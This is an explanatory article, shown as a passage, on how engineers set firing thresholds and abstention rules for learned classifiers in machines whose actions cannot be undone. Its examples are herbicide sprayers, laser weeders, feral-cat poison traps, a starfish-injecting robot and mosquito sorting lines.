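# Safety engineering for learned classifiers that trigger irreversible physical actions

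## What these machines do and how a wrong classification does harm

A classifier is a program that assigns what a sensor registers to a class, such as crop or weed. A learned classifier gets its rule from labelled examples, whereas older software follows a rule that a programmer wrote. Most classifiers only sort information. If an email program marks a message as spam by mistake, the user can move it back. But some machines connect the classifier to a laser, a nozzle or a syringe, and a mistake can burn a seedling or poison an animal, which nobody can undo. Safety engineers for these machines assume that the classifier will sometimes be wrong, and try to keep the errors few and the damage small.

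### From sensor to actuator

A targeted sprayer opens only the nozzles that pass over weeds, instead of covering the whole field with herbicide as an ordinary farm sprayer does. John Deere sells one called See & Spray. *Commercial sprayer efficiency for application success on targeted weeds* (Avent, Norsworthy and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps between the sprayer's cameras and nozzles.

The cameras photograph the ground, and the classifier gives each pixel a probability, called the confidence score, of being weed, crop or neither. A pixel counts as weed only if its weed score exceeds a set threshold. Processors then work out where the weed lies relative to the machine and open every nozzle whose droplets would land there. The nozzle is the actuator, the part that carries out the physical action.

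The farmer adjusts the threshold through a setting called spray sensitivity, which has five levels. In the 2022 version that Avent and colleagues tested, the highest sensitivity set the threshold to 0.4, the medium to 0.7 and the lowest to 0.9. If the pixels of a small pigweed score 0.8, the machine sprays the plant at the highest and medium settings but not at the lowest. With the threshold at zero, the machine sprayed the entire area.

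The classifier computes its score from the image alone, so only a check against real plants can show whether eight in ten plants that score 0.8 are weeds. The classifier also works on pixels, while a nozzle wets a patch of ground. Avent and colleagues recorded how densely the weeds grew partly because a small weed can get its dose when the nozzle opens for a larger neighbour. A wrong classification therefore does not always lead to a wrong action, and an action can miss its target even when the classification is correct.

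### Five machines

See & Spray has 36 cameras spaced a metre apart on a 120-foot boom, according to the trade magazine Vision Systems Design. Its classifiers are convolutional neural networks, a standard kind of image model, which the developers trained on millions of pictures. The command reaches the nozzle within milliseconds. John Deere's *See & Spray Ultimate* explains that one older version, Select, works only on fallow ground, where it detects green on brown soil by colour. The Ultimate version uses machine learning to find weeds among growing corn, soybean and cotton. John Deere (2026) has since merged these versions into a single second generation and added wheat, barley and canola. The new system still has 36 cameras, which scan roughly 2,500 square feet a second, according to the *Precision Agriculture Digital Digest* (2026).

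The laser weeder made by Carbon Robotics, a Seattle company, works in much the same way but kills weeds with heat. Cameras feed an on-board computer that tells crops from weeds, and lasers then kill each weed at the meristem, the point where a plant grows new tissue, according to Carbon Robotics' *Laserweeding technology*. The software must therefore locate a particular spot on each weed as well as recognise it. *Towards Efficient and Intelligent Laser Weeding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that the beam has to go straight to the weed's root to spare the crop. The current model, the LaserWeeder G2, has 24 lasers and can hit up to 10,000 weeds a minute, some no larger than the tip of a ballpoint pen, as Loria (2026) reports in *AI-powered LaserWeeder scans 150 million images to identify weeds*. The company trained its classifier on 150 million labelled plant images from more than 100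 crops. The chief executive told Wessling (2025), in *How Carbon Robotics built the large plant model*, that the machine can work in a crop new to it without retraining. Growers can also alter the classifier themselves by uploading two or three photographs, which changes the machine's behaviour at once.

Park rangers in Australia use the Felixer, a solar-powered box that stands beside a track and squirts poison gel onto passing feral cats. The cat swallows the poison, a compound called 1080, when it licks its fur clean. The early Felixers had no learned classifier. *Target Specificity of the Felixer Grooming "Trap"* (Read, Bowden and colleagues, 2019) describes the hand-written rule they used instead. Two activation beams and two blocking beams cross the path, and the trap fires only when an animal breaks both activation beams at once and leaves both blocking beams clear. To meet these conditions,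 an animal must be between 230 and 460 millimetres tall and more than 250 long, with over 60 millimetres of clearance under its belly, which rules out short-legged animals such as wombats. The rule also sets limits on how long the beams stay broken, to match a cat's gait. If anything breaks the top beam, the trap locks for 60 seconds, in case a taller animal then crouches. The rule uses no confidence score, because each condition is either met or not.

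Felixer models 3.0 and 3.1 apply a rule of this kind to lidar readings, which are distances measured by laser. Pedler, Read and colleagues (2024), in *Operational field trialling of Felixer™ grooming traps*, describe a conservative mode and a looser standard mode, both of which judge an object by its speed, angle and size. Many animals can meet these criteria. Reardon-Smith (2025), in *The bush turkey among the cats*, reports that Felixers fired on koalas, bush turkeys, wallabies and lambs when used outside the desert they were designed for, and that the makers responded by adding a camera with a learned classifier. Model 3.2 uses this camera together with the lidar, according to *Feral cat management tool*, an Australian guidance page.

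COTSbot, an underwater robot built by engineers at the Queensland University of Technology, injects crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral and can strip a reef in large outbreaks. An early detector looked for the animal's spiky texture, which some corals share, and was about 65 percent accurate, according to ASME's *Underwater Drone Hunts Coral-Eating Crown-of-Thorns Starfish*. The team then turned to machine learning and collected training images from cameras on divers' equipment. *Robotic detection and tracking of Crown-of-Thorns starfish* (Dayoub, Dunbabin and Corke, 2015) describes a random forest classifier, a large set of decision trees whose combined output gives a class probability. The robot's tracking software combines evidence from multiple frames. It keeps many estimates of the starfish's position, shifts them as the camera moves, and gives more weight to those where the classifier's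 probability is high.

The robot cruises 1.1 metres above the reef because its camera loses focus any closer, but its needle reaches only 0.9 metres. So it drops to inject a starfish, then retracts the needle and climbs again, all in about five seconds. A single dose kills the starfish within 24 hours and is harmless to everything else on the reef, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Poison-Injecting Robot Submarine Assassinates Sea Stars to Save Coral Reefs*. QUT's own account, *Eliminating invasive reef species*, describes a successor, RangerBot, that also navigates by vision.

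To suppress a wild mosquito population, a programme releases large numbers of males, which do not bite. It either sterilises them or infects them with *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that prevents their matings with uninfected wild females from producing viable offspring. The factory that rears the mosquitoes must keep females out of the release. *Advances in male sex separation for the support of mosquito control programs* (Duman-Scheel, 2026) reviews the methods. The simplest use a sieve or a pair of glass plates to separate the pupae by size, since females are larger. A sorting line from the technology company Verily sieves the insects and then checks them with a camera, letting through an estimated one female in 26 billion. Duman-Scheel calls the camera's program "custom industrial vision software", which could mean either a learned classifier or a hand-written rule.

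### Two errors with opposite costs

Each of these machines can act on something it should have left alone (a wrong firing, or false positive) or fail to act on something it should have (a miss, or false negative). The mosquito line's action is release, so a female in the release cage is a wrong firing and a male in the waste is a miss. Raising the threshold on the same classifier generally reduces wrong firings and increases misses. Which error a designer should worry about more depends on what the machine does to its target.

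| Machine | Wrong firing | Miss | Usually the costlier error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted sprayer, herbicide-tolerant crop (learned classifier) | Wasted herbicide | A weed that may outgrow later control and set seed | Miss |
| Laser weeder (learned classifier) | A dead crop plant | A weed that competes with the crop until someone removes it | Wrong firing |
| Felixer (hand-written rule in 3.0 and 3.1, learned classifier added in 3.2) | Poison on another animal, which a kangaroo tolerates and a dog may not | A cat that goes on hunting | Depends on which animals live nearby |
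| COTSbot (learned classifier) | A wasted dose, perhaps a needle stuck in coral | A starfish that goes on eating coral | Miss |
| Mosquito line, *Wolbachia* programme (size, sometimes with vision software) | An infected female that can breed in the wild | A wasted male | Wrong firing |

The sprayer and the laser weeder both detect weeds among crops, but missing a weed is the worse mistake for the sprayer, while hitting the crop is worse for the laser weeder. This is largely because of the crop's genes. Avent and colleagues ran their soybean and cotton trials with varieties that resist the herbicides glyphosate and glufosinate, so a needless spray of either wastes little more than the chemical. No crop variety resists a laser. If the farmer filled the same sprayer with a herbicide that the crop could not tolerate, hitting the crop would become a more serious mistake for the sprayer too, even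 though the classifier had not changed.

In mosquito programmes, the harm from releasing a female by mistake also depends on the method. Where the factory sterilises its insects with radiation, a stray female is probably sterile too, and Duman-Scheel notes that such a programme can work without removing every female. In a *Wolbachia* programme, infected females could pass the bacterium on to the wild population. Wild females that carry it may then be able to breed with the released males, which would make later releases less effective and threaten the whole method.

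The harm from a wrong Felixer classification depends mostly on which animal it poisons. The compound in 1080 occurs naturally in some Australian plants, and native animals that evolved alongside those plants tolerate it far better than cats do. Pedler and colleagues calculate that a 25-kilogram red kangaroo would have to swallow the contents of ten cartridges to reach the dose that kills half of such animals. A bilby, a marsupial of about one kilogram, would need only one and a half. Dogs and pet cats lack this tolerance, and according to the guidance page, older units may pose an unacceptable risk to koalas and some ground-dwelling birds.

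### What makes an action irreversible

Here, an action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effect with acceptable effort. No treatment can revive a seedling after a laser has burnt out its growing point, for example. A programme could in principle recapture an infected female mosquito, but finding her among the wild ones would take too much effort. COTSbot's stuck needle is a milder case, because divers can go down and pull it out.

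A remedy can also come too late. Pedler and colleagues found that when Felixer traps fired on cats wearing satellite collars, the cats that died lay motionless between one and a half and seven hours later. The traps stand unattended and store their photographs on a flash drive, so by the time a ranger sees a picture of the wrong animal, that animal has probably died.

An irreversible action is not always serious. Herbicide sprayed on a tolerant soybean plant can't be recovered, but the loss hardly matters. Small losses can add up, though, when a machine acts quickly. If one in a thousand of the laser weeder's shots hit a crop plant, a machine at its top rate of 10,000 shots a minute would kill ten crop plants a minute, or 600 an hour. That error rate is hypothetical, but it shows why a high accuracy figure is of little use for judging harm until it is multiplied by the number of actions.

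Waiting often does harm in these cases, so doing nothing is not always the safe choice for a machine in doubt. An adult crown-of-thorns starfish can eat up to 10 square metres of coral a year, and a fifth recorded outbreak is now emerging on the northern Great Barrier Reef, according to Xinhua's *Scientists attract wild starfish using natural lure on Great Barrier Reef* (2026). Culling the starfish still depends on trained divers. Cats kill an estimated 2.5 billion native animals in Australia each year, according to Reardon-Smith, and some of the prey species are close to extinction.

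Missing a weed can be as irreversible as killing a crop plant. In *Optimizing John Deere See & Spray™*, Avent, Norsworthy and colleagues warn farmers that if the first targeted spray misses Palmer amaranth, a fast-growing pigweed, it probably can't be controlled afterward. The surviving plants then set seed. In *Precision agriculture research measures effectiveness of See & Spray technology*, Lovett (2025) reports that the low sensitivity setting increased the amount of weed seed in the soil by 280 percent a year in a three-year Arkansas trial.

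A designer also has to choose a default state, which is what the machine does when it has no usable classification. John Deere's See & Spray Select, for example, enters a fallback mode if the boom leaves its permitted height range or a sensor fails. The nozzles then either shut off or spray everything beneath them, depending on how the farmer has configured the machine, according to Sprayers101's *John Deere See & Spray Select*. Shutting off leaves weeds alive, and spraying everything loses the savings the farmer bought the machine for.

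Engineers have four main views on how to make such machines safe. One is to weigh the harm of both errors and let the machine act only when the expected harm of a wrong firing is lower than that of a miss. Another is to let the classifier abstain in doubtful cases, so that the machine goes to a default state or a person decides. Engineers who trust the classifier less limit the damage from outside it, for example with interlocks, which are devices or fixed rules that block the action unless some condition is met, whatever the classifier's score. The fourth view is that a person should take part in the decision and answer for irreversible actions.

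## Setting the firing threshold by the cost of each error

Engineers who hold the first view have the machine fire whenever firing costs less on average than holding back. They calculate this from the classifier's estimate of the probability that the target is a weed and a cost assigned to each kind of error. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) works out this reasoning for classifiers in general. It implies that a machine should sometimes act on the less likely class. In Elkan's example, a bank refuses a large card payment that is probably honest, because a fraud would cost far more than an annoyed customer. Similarly, a sprayer may do best to spray a plant that is probably a soybean.

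### From two prices to a threshold

Call the probability that the plant is a weed p, the cost of a wrong firing C_wrong and the cost of a miss C_miss. If the machine fires, it makes an error with probability 1 − p, so firing costs (1 − p) × C_wrong on average. If it holds, it makes an error with probability p, so holding costs p × C_miss. Firing is cheaper when

(1 − p) × C_wrong < p × C_miss,

which rearranges to

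p > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_miss).

The fraction on the right is the threshold. If a needless spray wastes one cent of herbicide and a missed weed costs the farmer five cents, the threshold is 0.01 / 0.06, or 0.17, so the sprayer should fire even at a plant with a one-in-five chance of being a weed. For a laser in a lettuce field, where a dead lettuce costs 50 cents and a missed weed still costs five, the threshold rises to 0.50 / 0.55, or 0.91. The prices are invented, but they show that two machines with identical classifiers can need very different thresholds. The table gives the average cost of each choice in cents per plant.

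| Probability of weed | Sprayer fires | Sprayer holds | Laser fires | Laser holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 45 | 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 0.80 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 10 | 4.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 4.75 | 2.5 | 4.75 |

The main argument for setting the threshold this way is that, if the probabilities and costs are right, no other threshold on the same scores gives a lower average cost. A threshold of 0.5 is correct only when both errors cost the same. Anyone who sets a threshold accepts some ratio of costs, even without working it out, and the formula makes that ratio explicit. Only the ratio matters because, as Elkan points out, multiplying every cost by the same number changes no decision. A grower therefore only has to judge, for example, that losing one lettuce costs as much as missing ten weeds.

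The costs must be measured from the same baseline. Elkan shows how easily this goes wrong with a public set of loan data, whose cost table lists a cost for turning away a good customer but none for turning away a bad one. The bank lends nothing and has the same cash in either case, so the two entries should match. Similarly, spraying a real weed uses a cent of herbicide, so the five cents for a miss must be the weed's damage minus the cent saved by not spraying. If the weed does only five cents of damage in all, C_miss is four cents and the threshold is 0.20.

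The engineer can also change the error costs without retraining the classifier. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) makes this point about any calibrated classifier, meaning one whose scores match real frequencies. Elkan likewise advises developers to train on the examples as they come and apply the costs afterwards. A change in how common weeds are doesn't require retraining either. Suppose half the plants in the training pictures were weeds, and the machine now works in a field where one plant in ten is. In training, a score of 0.9 meant odds of nine to one that the plant was a weed. Weeds are now nine times rarer relative to crops, so the odds fall to one to one and the probability to 0.5. Elkan proves that this correction is exact as long as weeds and crops each look as they did in training.

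The formula depends on the model's scores being well calibrated. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) counted a wrong automatic action as equal to ten human reviews. It found that with the formula's threshold, a calibrated model's average loss was 0.248 reviews per item, close to the 0.234 from a threshold tuned on data, while an uncalibrated model's was 0.99.

### What a sprayer's settings imply about prices

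Avent and colleagues tested John Deere's commercial sprayer at its highest, medium and lowest sensitivity (firing thresholds of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9) in corn, cotton and soybean across five US states, and compared these settings with spraying everything.

Before each application, the researchers marked weeds with numbered stakes and recorded each plant's species, size and position. They added blue dye to the herbicide and checked each weed for it immediately after spraying. They analysed 7,164 of the 7,971 marked weeds. They excluded species with too few plants or too few misses to analyse, and all plants above about 25 centimetres, because the sprayer never missed a plant that large. The remaining weeds were therefore somewhat harder to hit than the full set. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate the chance of hitting a weed of typical size in each group.

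| Weed group | Everything sprayed (threshold 0) | Lowest sensitivity (threshold 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Morningglories | 99.6% | 84.4% |
| Grasses | 99.1% | 70.3% |
| Low-growing broadleaf weeds | 99.1% | 68.8% |
| Prickly sida and velvetleaf | 98.9% | 62.9% |
| Yellow nutsedge | 98.5% | 55.8% |
| Pigweeds | 98.0% | 48.3% |

The threshold affected the chance of a hit more than the weed's species, size or position did. Its effect was largest for pigweeds, the group growers most need to hit. For a pigweed 2.5 centimetres tall and wide, growing between soybean rows, the chance of a hit was 91.1 percent at the highest sensitivity, 73.3 percent at the medium and 53.2 percent at the lowest.

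Solving the formula for the cost ratio shows when each threshold would make sense. A threshold of 0.4 makes sense if a needless spray costs two-thirds as much as a missed weed, 0.7 if it costs 2.3 times as much, and 0.9 if it costs nine times as much. On soybeans that tolerate the herbicide, a needless spray costs far less than a missed pigweed, so even the threshold for the highest sensitivity looks too high. This is a rough reading, because the machine applies its threshold to pixels while the costs are per plant, and its scores may not be true probabilities. Avent and colleagues say the lowest sensitivity is for special jobs rather than ordinary weeding, such as giving large weeds an extra dose while a second set of nozzles sprays the whole field.

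The researchers looked for dye on weeds but did not record how much crop or bare soil the nozzles wetted, so nobody can calculate from the trial how much needless spray the higher sensitivities caused. The dye count also includes undetected weeds that were sprayed only because they stood next to a detected one, so the classifier probably missed more weeds than the sprayer did.

John Deere and its subsidiary Blue River Technology paid for the work, and three of the twelve authors work for Blue River. These ties are a reason to treat the results with care, although the finding that the machine can miss half the pigweeds does not favor the sponsors. Software updates since 2022 may have improved performance, according to the paper.

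A farmer can't do this arithmetic in the cab because the display shows only a scale from lowest to highest, without the thresholds or any estimate of what each setting will miss. The company can also change the thresholds from year to year. Avent and colleagues suggest that the operator choose a weed size and let the machine find a threshold at which it hits such weeds more than 90 percent of the time. This would be easier to use, but it fixes the miss rate without considering the cost of needless sprays.

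### Lasers among seedlings

With a weeding laser, hitting the crop is a worse error than missing a weed. In 2024, researchers from Rutgers and Cornell tested a Carbon Robotics demonstration machine on beet, spinach and pea in three trials in New Jersey and New York. According to the study's abstract, reproduced in *Lasers match common herbicides at zapping weeds* (2025), the laser controlled upright weeds at least as well as standard herbicides and reduced weed biomass by at least 97 percent by the end of the season, compared with untreated plots. Crop stunting did not exceed 1 percent. A later Rutgers summary for growers (2026) puts crop injury slightly higher, at about 1 percent in peas and 2 to 3 percent in spinach and beets.

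The Rutgers scientist Thierry Besançon saw no laser damage to the crops, although some of the weeds stood half a centimetre from a seedling, according to Rutgers' *Blast Them*. Liu and colleagues found no wrong firings in a simulated test of their own laser system, but the test was fairly easy because their pictures came from three experimental fields where all the crops were at the seedling stage.

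These results are encouraging, but they don't include the error rate that the formula's critics would want. A 2 percent injury figure could mean that the laser killed two seedlings in a hundred or that it slightly injured many plants. Neither the abstract nor the growers' summary gives the threshold at which the machine fired.

The yield gains also need careful interpretation. Crop biomass was at least 30 percent higher where the laser replaced herbicides, and in New York laser weeding alone raised spinach yields by 39 to 56 percent. *From Conventional to Connected* (Besancon and Sosnoskie, 2025), a webinar by the leaders of the trials, explains that a downpour followed by temperatures above 90°F baked the New York soil into a crust, and seedlings already stressed by the herbicide struggled to break through. Much of the gain therefore reflects herbicide damage that season and is weak evidence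 of how well the laser told spinach from weeds.

The laser was less effective against purslane, which kept emerging, and against annual grasses, whose growing points are better protected. A machine can classify a grass correctly, hit it and still fail to kill it. If only half the shots at grasses work, firing at one saves 2.5 cents on average instead of five. In the lettuce example, this raises the threshold from 0.91 to 0.95, because the benefit of a correct shot has halved while the loss from a wrong one is unchanged.

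The same researchers found that the harm from a wrong spray depends heavily on the herbicide and the crop. In New Jersey, they used Spin-Aid, a herbicide that can harm spinach in hot weather. Spraying it over the whole plot stunted the crop by 40 percent, compared with 3 percent for a sprayer that aimed at individual weeds. They also tried a simpler sprayer, which fires at anything containing chlorophyll, in vineyards and blueberry fields. It injured grapevines less than ordinary band spraying did, but it injured blueberries more early in the season because it sprayed the young shoots that renew the bushes. The sprayer did not distinguish crops from weeds in either place, but spraying a blueberry shoot did much more harm than spraying a grapevine.

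Few real prices for these machines are available yet. Besancon and Sosnoskie had focused on whether the technology works and were just starting to bring in an economist, although growers ask about cost at every meeting. Equipment makers had lent them some of the machines.

### Prices when someone else bears the loss

In the examples so far, the farmer bears all the cost of both errors, but other people often bear part of it. Besancon and Sosnoskie describe farms in New Jersey where different crops grow close together and herbicide can drift onto a neighbour's vines.

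Suppose each squirt does an average of two cents of damage to the vineyard next door. The herbicide drifts whether or not the target is a weed, so every firing costs three cents, including the cent of herbicide. A weed left alone still does six cents of damage, which is the five cents from the first example plus the cent that killing it would have cost. Firing is worthwhile only when six cents times p exceeds three cents, which gives a threshold of 0.5. A farmer who ignores the vineyard would use 0.17. Both thresholds follow from their prices, but the mathematics can't determine which prices to use. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) makes the general point that a cost function expresses the costs and preferences of a particular decision maker.

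A regulator can try to correct this by changing the farmer's incentives. The US Environmental Protection Agency awards points for measures that protect endangered species from herbicides, and Avent and colleagues expect some farmers to choose a lower sensitivity to earn them. The points discourage needless spraying, as intended, but they also encourage leaving real weeds unsprayed, because they depend on the area sprayed and not on whether the machine identified weeds correctly.

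The manufacturer also has a financial interest in where the threshold is set. John Deere (2025) reports that customers used See & Spray on more than five million acres that year and cut their use of the relevant herbicides by nearly half. Under one payment plan, the company charges five dollars for each acre of crop that the machine leaves unsprayed. Farmers pay nothing if they save nothing, but the company earns more when the machine sprays less. The charge doesn't account for missed weeds, which the farmer may only discover weeks later. Because the company also chooses the thresholds behind the settings, there is a good case for publishing them, as Avent and colleagues request.

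Protected animals are harder to value because nobody sells them. A ranger running a Felixer cat trap might judge that poisoning one bilby is as bad as letting 100 cats pass, which gives a threshold of 0.99. A ratio of 1,000 gives 0.999. Any threshold trades some risk to bilbies against some cats, so refusing to name a ratio because it would be arbitrary doesn't avoid the choice. A stronger objection is that the ratio should rise as the bilby population shrinks, since losing one bilby from a group of ten matters more than losing one from ten thousand. Elkan's method can handle this because it allows the cost of an error to vary from case to case, as it does with the size of a card payment, but somebody must keep the ratio up to date.

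*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a study of donated kidneys, suggests how to proceed when people disagree about how to weigh the two errors. It uses the same formula to decide whether a kidney should stay in the normal order of offers or leave it, and tries seven ratios for weighing one error against the other, which move the threshold from 0.91 down to 0.10. Readers who reject one ratio can look at another. Wildlife managers could do the same for a trap, and show each group how many bilbies would be poisoned and how many cats would survive under its preferred ratio.

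Engineers have less data for checking a threshold when the animal it protects matters more, however. When a wrong action was counted as being as bad as 100 reviews, *Confidence Is Not a Promise* found that tuning one model's threshold on past cases gave worse results than the formula, at 0.90 reviews per item against 0.59. So few errors remained at that level that the tuning depended on a handful of cases.

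### Whether irreversibility calls for a margin

The formula gives a 50-cent loss the same weight whether or not anyone can reverse it. Many people feel that a machine should be more careful when the loss is permanent, and economists have examined that intuition. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) concludes that efficient policy will generally restrict development somewhat when it would permanently destroy a natural environment.

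Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument in two periods. In the first, society can clear a piece of land or preserve it. Clearing it ends the matter. If society preserves the land, it learns by the second period how much the land is worth in each state, and can still clear it then. Preserving the land therefore brings an extra benefit, which economists call option value:

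option value = E[max(preserve, clear)] − max(E[preserve], E[clear]).

Here E means the average over everything society might learn, and "preserve" and "clear" stand for the later benefit of each choice. The first term is the average result of learning the facts and then picking the better course, and the second is the result of having to pick one course in advance. Knowing the facts first can't make the average worse, so option value is never negative. Analysts who only compare averages leave option value out, as Fisher admits to having done.

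The same reasoning applies to a laser weeder and a plant that may be a weed. At the lettuce prices used earlier, suppose the classifier gives the plant a 0.92 probability of being a weed. Firing costs an average of 0.08 × 50, or 4.0 cents, and sparing the plant permanently costs 0.92 × 5, or 4.6 cents, so the basic rule is to fire. But suppose the machine will pass again next week, when the plant will be large enough to identify with certainty, and a weed would do only one cent of damage in the meantime. Waiting then costs 0.92 × 1, or about 0.9 cents, which is roughly three cents less than firing.

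Once the engineer counts waiting as a choice, holding fire on the first pass costs one cent instead of five, so the threshold for firing at once rises from 0.91 to 0.50 / 0.51, or 0.98. This extra margin comes from ordinary expected cost. Fisher stresses that option value doesn't depend on any dislike of risk. A designer who wants extra caution for irreversible shots can use the same formula to calculate how much to add.

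The margin disappears if waiting provides no new information. If next week's picture were just as ambiguous, the laser would face the same 4.0-cent bet after losing another 0.9 cents, and it should have fired at once. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* makes the same point about public projects, where delay has no value if nobody can resolve the uncertainty. Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) showed that for an all-or-nothing choice, option value can't exceed the value of information in the decision as a whole. In the lettuce example, perfect knowledge would save four cents, so no delay that costs more than that is worth it.

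Few studies have measured option value. The OECD describes one on forests in Costa Rica, where option value justified some extra conservation but mattered considerably less than estimating the forest's ordinary values accurately. If the same holds for weeding machines, a designer should estimate the price of a dead lettuce accurately before refining the margin for delay.

Averages can also mislead because errors sometimes occur together. A grower can absorb a 50-cent loss a hundred times in a season, but a faulty software update might kill a whole field of lettuce in an afternoon and put the farm out of business. It is reasonable to guard against that risk more than expected cost alone would justify, but raising the threshold is a poor way to do so, because wrong classifications with high confidence scores will pass almost any threshold.

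### When waiting can't be undone either

The argument for waiting holds only if the machine can still act later. Laser weeding often meets this condition fairly well, because growers need several passes a season anyway. A second look therefore adds little work, although larger weeds take more energy and slow the machine down.

A sprayer working against pigweed, by contrast, may not be able to correct a missed weed on the next pass. Palmer amaranth, a type of pigweed, can grow 29 centimetres in a week, according to Avent and colleagues. Farmers usually wait 14 days before spraying again, and the herbicides work poorly on weeds taller than about eight centimetres. By then the camera will recognise the weed easily, but the weed will be too tall for the herbicides to work well. The OECD describes the same problem in climate policy, where money spent on cutting emissions may be unrecoverable and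 the warming caused by delay may be irreversible.

Permanent harm from waiting can lower the threshold. In the laser example, if a weed would set seed before the next pass and clearing its offspring would cost 60 cents, waiting on the plant with a 0.92 probability of being a weed costs 55 cents on average, compared with 4.0 cents for firing. The threshold falls to 0.50 / 1.10, or 0.45, so the laser should fire even when a plant is slightly more likely to be a lettuce than a weed. The build-up of weed seed in the Arkansas sprayer trial suggests that such costs are real, though the right figure per plant is uncertain.

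Herbicide resistance adds to the harm from a miss, by an amount that is harder to estimate. Avent and colleagues point out that weeds missed while small may be too large to kill fully at the next spraying, and that plants at the edge of a spray patch may get only a partial dose. Weeds that survive weak doses can speed the evolution of resistance. Lasers avoid that problem, but Besancon and Sosnoskie worry about another that could affect any machine with a camera. Weeds that look like the crop are more likely to escape and set seed, so over the years a field may fill with weeds the classifier can't recognise. If this happens, each miss makes later misses more likely, and an estimate of the harm based on one season's damage is too low.

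## Letting the machine decline to decide

A laser weeder's classifier can abstain when it has low confidence in how it has classified a plant. The machine then postpones the decision to fire by leaving the plant for its next pass or sending a picture to a person. Designers who deliberately build in abstention expect the classifier's errors to be concentrated among these low-confidence plants, so that the machine can avoid many errors by giving up a few decisions.

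### What a referral may cost

Suppose the machine can refer any plant to a person who always identifies it correctly, at a cost of c per plant. Firing still costs (1 − p) × C_wrong on average and holding costs p × C_miss, while a referral costs c whatever the plant turns out to be. Referring is cheaper than firing when c < (1 − p) × C_wrong, and cheaper than holding when c < p × C_miss. Rearranging both conditions for p gives the band in which the machine should refer:

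c / C_miss < p < 1 − c / C_wrong.

In the lettuce field, killing a lettuce costs 50 cents and missing a weed costs five. If a referral costs two cents, the machine should refer any plant whose probability of being a weed is between 0.40 and 0.96. At a probability of 0.80, firing costs ten cents on average, holding fire costs four, and referring costs two. At 0.97, firing costs only 1.5 cents on average, so the laser should fire without a referral.

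Engineers call this Chow's rule, after the author of *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). In its simplest form, which *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out, both errors cost 1 and the machine refuses every case with a probability between c and 1 − c. Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, covers unequal costs and gives the condition for the band to exist at all:

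c < C_wrong × C_miss / (C_wrong + C_miss).

The right-hand side is the cost of the most doubtful plant when the machine must choose between firing and holding. For the laser it is 4.5 cents. For a sprayer that wastes one cent on a needless squirt and loses five on a missed weed, it is 0.83 cents, which pays for about 1.25 seconds of a person's time at an assumed wage of 24 dollars an hour. Such a sprayer should just spray the doubtful plant. With a cat trap, saving a bilby would easily justify a ranger's time, but the animal will have walked past before the ranger can open the picture, so referring the decision has the same effect as not firing.

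*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) points out that, with accurate probabilities, the option to abstain can't raise the average loss, because the machine abstains only where doing so has a lower expected loss than either verdict. The probabilities only need to be accurate near the edges of the abstention band. For example, a laser whose band has an upper edge of 0.96 does the same thing at 0.97 as at 0.99.

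The referral cost is harder to estimate. Hu notes that the costs of errors may be inferred from the application, but the cost of a refusal is generally unknown. It can also depend on the plant, since a delay lets a weed grow but does not harm a lettuce, and Hu's general formula allows for this variation. If the person sometimes misidentifies the plant, c must also include the average cost of those mistakes.

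### Trading errors against decisions

A designer who has no figures for how bad an error or an abstention would be can still measure how abstention changes the error rate. A selective classifier is a classifier with a rule for when to abstain, usually a minimum confidence. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes its performance with two numbers. Coverage is the share of cases it decides, and selective risk is the average loss, often the error rate, on those cases. Plotting risk against coverage for every possible minimum gives the risk–coverage curve.

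Suppose a classifier identifies 900 of 1,000 plants correctly. If it were more confident in every correct verdict than in any wrong one, it could refuse the 100 plants it was least confident about and make no errors on the rest. If it refused only 50, it would decide 950 and get 50 wrong, an error rate of 5.3 percent. If its confidence were unrelated to whether it was correct, the error rate would stay at about 10 percent however many plants it refused.

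Real classifiers fall somewhere between these cases. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) traces the shortfall from the ideal curve to several causes, including ambiguous pictures, models too simple for the task, and confidence scores that put cases in the wrong order. In its experiments on synthetic data and on image and language benchmarks, the usual ways of recalibrating scores did little to close the gap. Turning every 0.9 into 0.8 leaves the plants in the same order, so a machine that refuses 50 plants in 1,000 still refuses the same 50. Methods that change the order, such as combining the outputs of several models, help more.

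Recalibration matters for Chow's rule because the edges of its band are probabilities. If a laser's classifier were overconfident, too few plants would fall inside the band, and the laser would fire at some it should have referred. The order of the scores determines which error rates are attainable at each coverage, and calibration affects whether the machine operates at the error rate and coverage its designer intended.

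*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways of choosing that point. The designer can set the highest acceptable error rate and have the classifier decide as many cases as possible, or set the share of cases it decides and minimize errors. A grower who can't accept losing more than one lettuce in a thousand would start from the error rate, while a company with only three people to look at pictures would start from the share. But the usual curve counts a burnt lettuce and a missed weed as one error each, so a laser's designer should plot wrong firings separately.

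Chow's paper also shows how to calculate the error rate from the refusals. Suppose the machine refuses any verdict with more than a 5 percent chance of being wrong, and lowering this limit to 4 percent makes it refuse ten more plants. Each of those plants had a 4 to 5 percent chance of error, so the change prevented 0.4 to 0.5 errors on average. Adding up such steps gives the total number of errors without anyone labelling a plant, but only if the machine's scores are true probabilities.

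A low confidence score identifies only some of the cases a machine should refuse to decide. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguous cases from novel ones. A weed seedling that looks just like spinach is ambiguous, and more training pictures won't help if the camera can't capture the difference. A lamb is novel to a trap trained only on pictures of cats and wallabies. An ordinary neural network learns to divide pictures among the classes it was trained on, so it may classify the lamb as a cat with high confidence.

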